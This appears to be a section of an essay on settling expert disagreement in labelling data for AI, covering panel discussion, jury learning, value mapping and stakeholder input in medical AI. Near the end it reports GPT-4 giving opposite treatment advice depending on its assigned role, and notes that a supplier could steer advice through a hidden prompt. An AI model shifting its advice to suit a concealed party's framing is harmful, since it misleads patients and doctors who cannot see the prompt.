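The usual ways to settle a disagreement are voting and discussion. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017) compared the two on photographs of the eye that specialists examined for damage caused by diabetes. A majority vote of three retina specialists found 88.1 percent of the moderate or worse cases that the panel identified after discussion, which was better than individual specialists did. The comparison is biased towards discussion, because the study treated the panel's final decision as the truth.

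Discussion works well on images because a specialist who has noticed something can point to it. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, radiologists resolved 88 percent of their disagreements within two rounds. They usually reported more problems afterward than before, which suggests that some had overlooked something.

Discussion is less likely to settle differences of principle. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would have helped their psychiatrists, because one of them would have had to give up a defensible view of good care. If the psychiatrists had eventually agreed, it might have been out of conformity. The study didn't test this, though, and people who disagree on principle sometimes change their minds when they hear a good argument.

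Language models can't yet be relied on to discuss disagreements on experts' behalf. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) examined 336 remarks that two experts had labelled differently before agreeing on a label. Models that played the experts in a simulated debate could see both original labels, but they reached the experts' final decision only about half the time. If the experts always settled on one of their two labels, choosing between them at random would have done about as well.

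*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a process that distinguishes unclear tasks from what the paper calls "reasonable pluralism", or deep disagreement among sensible experts. The process sends cases of reasonable pluralism to a larger group of experts for a decision. The result then depends less on who was on the first panel, but a developer who keeps only the decision still loses the minority's view.

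### Choosing a jury

A developer can also keep every rater's view and decide later whose should count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) did this in *Jury Learning* with ratings of how toxic online comments were. They trained a model to predict how each rater would judge a new comment. The user then describes a jury of 12, for example by specifying how many women or conservatives it should include. The program draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and uses the median of the 100 averages.

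Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed 16 of them. These juries reached a different decision from a standard model on about 14 percent of comments, mostly the more divisive ones. The system predicted the chosen jurors' own ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for the standard model.

The obvious weakness is that whoever picks the jury can determine the result. Gordon and colleagues accept that a jury of racists would produce a racist model, and they recommend publishing who is on the jury. That would at least make the choice visible, whereas the result of an ordinary majority vote depends on who happened to label the data, which readers can't see.

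Later work supports predicting individuals' judgments but not assuming that members of a group agree. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that language models couldn't predict people's ratings from characteristics such as age and gender alone, and did better when they learned from each person's own ratings. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) introduced a model that matched or beat jury learning on several datasets and trained about twice as fast. Even with better predictions, a hospital would still have to decide who should be on its jury.

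The toxicity data came from thousands of raters, but a hospital might have only a dozen psychiatrists, so each would need to judge many cases. The hospital would also want to choose jurors by their approach to care more than by age or gender. It could do this if experts stated their approach before they started rating, as Jafari and colleagues suggest. But if the jury votes only on whether to disclose, its verdict can still conflict with the reasons its members share.

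### Mapping which values people judge wiser

Some conflicts may be shallower than they look. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tested a way to find out with 500 Americans representative of the country by age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three difficult questions that a user might ask a chatbot, such as what a Christian girl should do about a pregnancy. GPT-4 then interviewed them about what the chatbot should consider in its reply.

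If somebody answered with a slogan, GPT-4 asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to, much as an analyst using the critical decision method would. It turned the answers into a card that described the person's value as a list of things to look out for. Depending on the card, the chatbot might have to help the girl find people with more life experience or help her make her own decision.

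GPT-4 also wrote short stories in which a person moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values for that kind of situation. They then ranked the values with PageRank, treating each arrow as a recommendation. The map had 85 values and 100 arrows.

About 89 percent of participants felt well represented, and the same share thought their value ended up in a fair position. The map also seemed to pick up relevant experience without anyone naming experts in advance. "Informed Autonomy", the value mentioned most often by women who had faced a decision about abortion, rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This is encouraging, but the evidence covers only one value on one question.

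The stories are the weakest part of the method. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have been responding to a persuasive story. A good check would be to show other people a story in which somebody moves in the opposite direction. Klingefjord and colleagues also hadn't trained a model on the map, so the study can't show whether such a model would give better advice.

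*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) has since included the method in a wider programme for building values into AI and institutions. It argues that the interviews filter out slogans and reveal the criteria people actually use. This is plausible, but it needs to be tested on professionals. The two psychiatrists who disagreed about disclaimers might both accept that a chatbot should say it is an AI at the start of a conversation and again if the user seems to forget. But they might still disagree, and Klingefjord and colleagues accept that some conflicts cannot be resolved this way.

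### Should experts alone decide?

All these methods can be used with a panel of professionals, but other people also have a stake in the answer. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, give the example of a healthy 14-year-old boy who is shorter than about 90 percent of boys his age. Growth hormone would mean two years of daily injections and a small risk of side effects, and he might gain little or no height. His doctor may think the treatment isn't worth it, while the boy may want even two extra centimetres. His parents, his insurer and the drug's manufacturer may each have yet another view.

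Better medical evidence would not necessarily resolve the disagreement. Suppose everyone agrees that the boy has a 40 percent chance of gaining two centimetres. If he values that gain at 10 points and puts the burden of the injections at 3, treatment is worth 0.4 × 10 − 3 = 1 point to him. If the doctor values the gain at only 5 points, treatment is worth 0.4 × 5 − 3 = −1 point, so they reach opposite conclusions.

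A language model can argue for any of these positions. When Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the boy's case, it argued for the hormone in the role of the specialist and against it in the role of the insurer, according to JournalFeed's *Medical AI*. One of the researchers, Isaac Kohane, was still warning about this a year later in a talk reported in Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025). He showed that the AI's clinical and moral judgement changed with its frame of reference, although the patient and the facts stayed the same. An insurer that supplies a hospital's software could therefore influence the advice with a few lines in a prompt that neither doctor nor patient sees.

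Values can also enter through technical choices that seem neutral. Yu and colleagues describe a standard equation for estimating how well a patient's kidneys work, which used to include an adjustment for Black patients. The adjustment made the estimates more accurate on average, but in 2020 major hospitals began to challenge it, partly because it could delay Black patients' access to a transplant. A national task force later recommended a new equation without race. Specialists were well placed to measure the accuracy, but patients had a strong claim to a say in weighing it against fair access.

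The case for letting experts set the norms is that they know about consequences other people may overlook. A member of the public might want psychologists to report every violent fantasy, without realising that patients would then stop mentioning them. Experts also have duties to unpopular patients whom a majority might not care to protect. But knowing what a policy will do is different from knowing how much each result matters, and clinicians have interests of their own, such as avoiding lawsuits.

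It makes sense to divide the questions among different people. In the psychologist's case, clinicians should estimate the risk and lawyers should say what the law permits. Patients and possible victims, such as the former girlfriend, should help decide how serious a risk must be to justify breaking a confidence, because they would live with the answer. The hospital should ask them before a case arises, when most people don't know whether they might one day be the patient or the possible victim.

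Including more people will probably produce more disagreement, as Jafari and colleagues expect. They also point out that strict rules about disclaimers may drive away people who have no other support, while loose ones may lead users to mistake a chatbot for a therapist. Even if a panel of psychiatrists all agreed on a rule, they would still be choosing which of these groups to put at risk.

Whoever decides, users should be able to find out what the decision was. In the journal NEJM AI, Kohane, Susan Wolf and others propose labels for clinical AI tools that show which values take priority in each tool. The University of Minnesota Consortium's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* lists saving money, respecting patients' choices and treating aggressively as examples. A hospital should still test the model itself. For example, it could give the model cases like the boy's without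 assigning it a role, then compare its recommendations with what patients, doctors and insurers would each choose.
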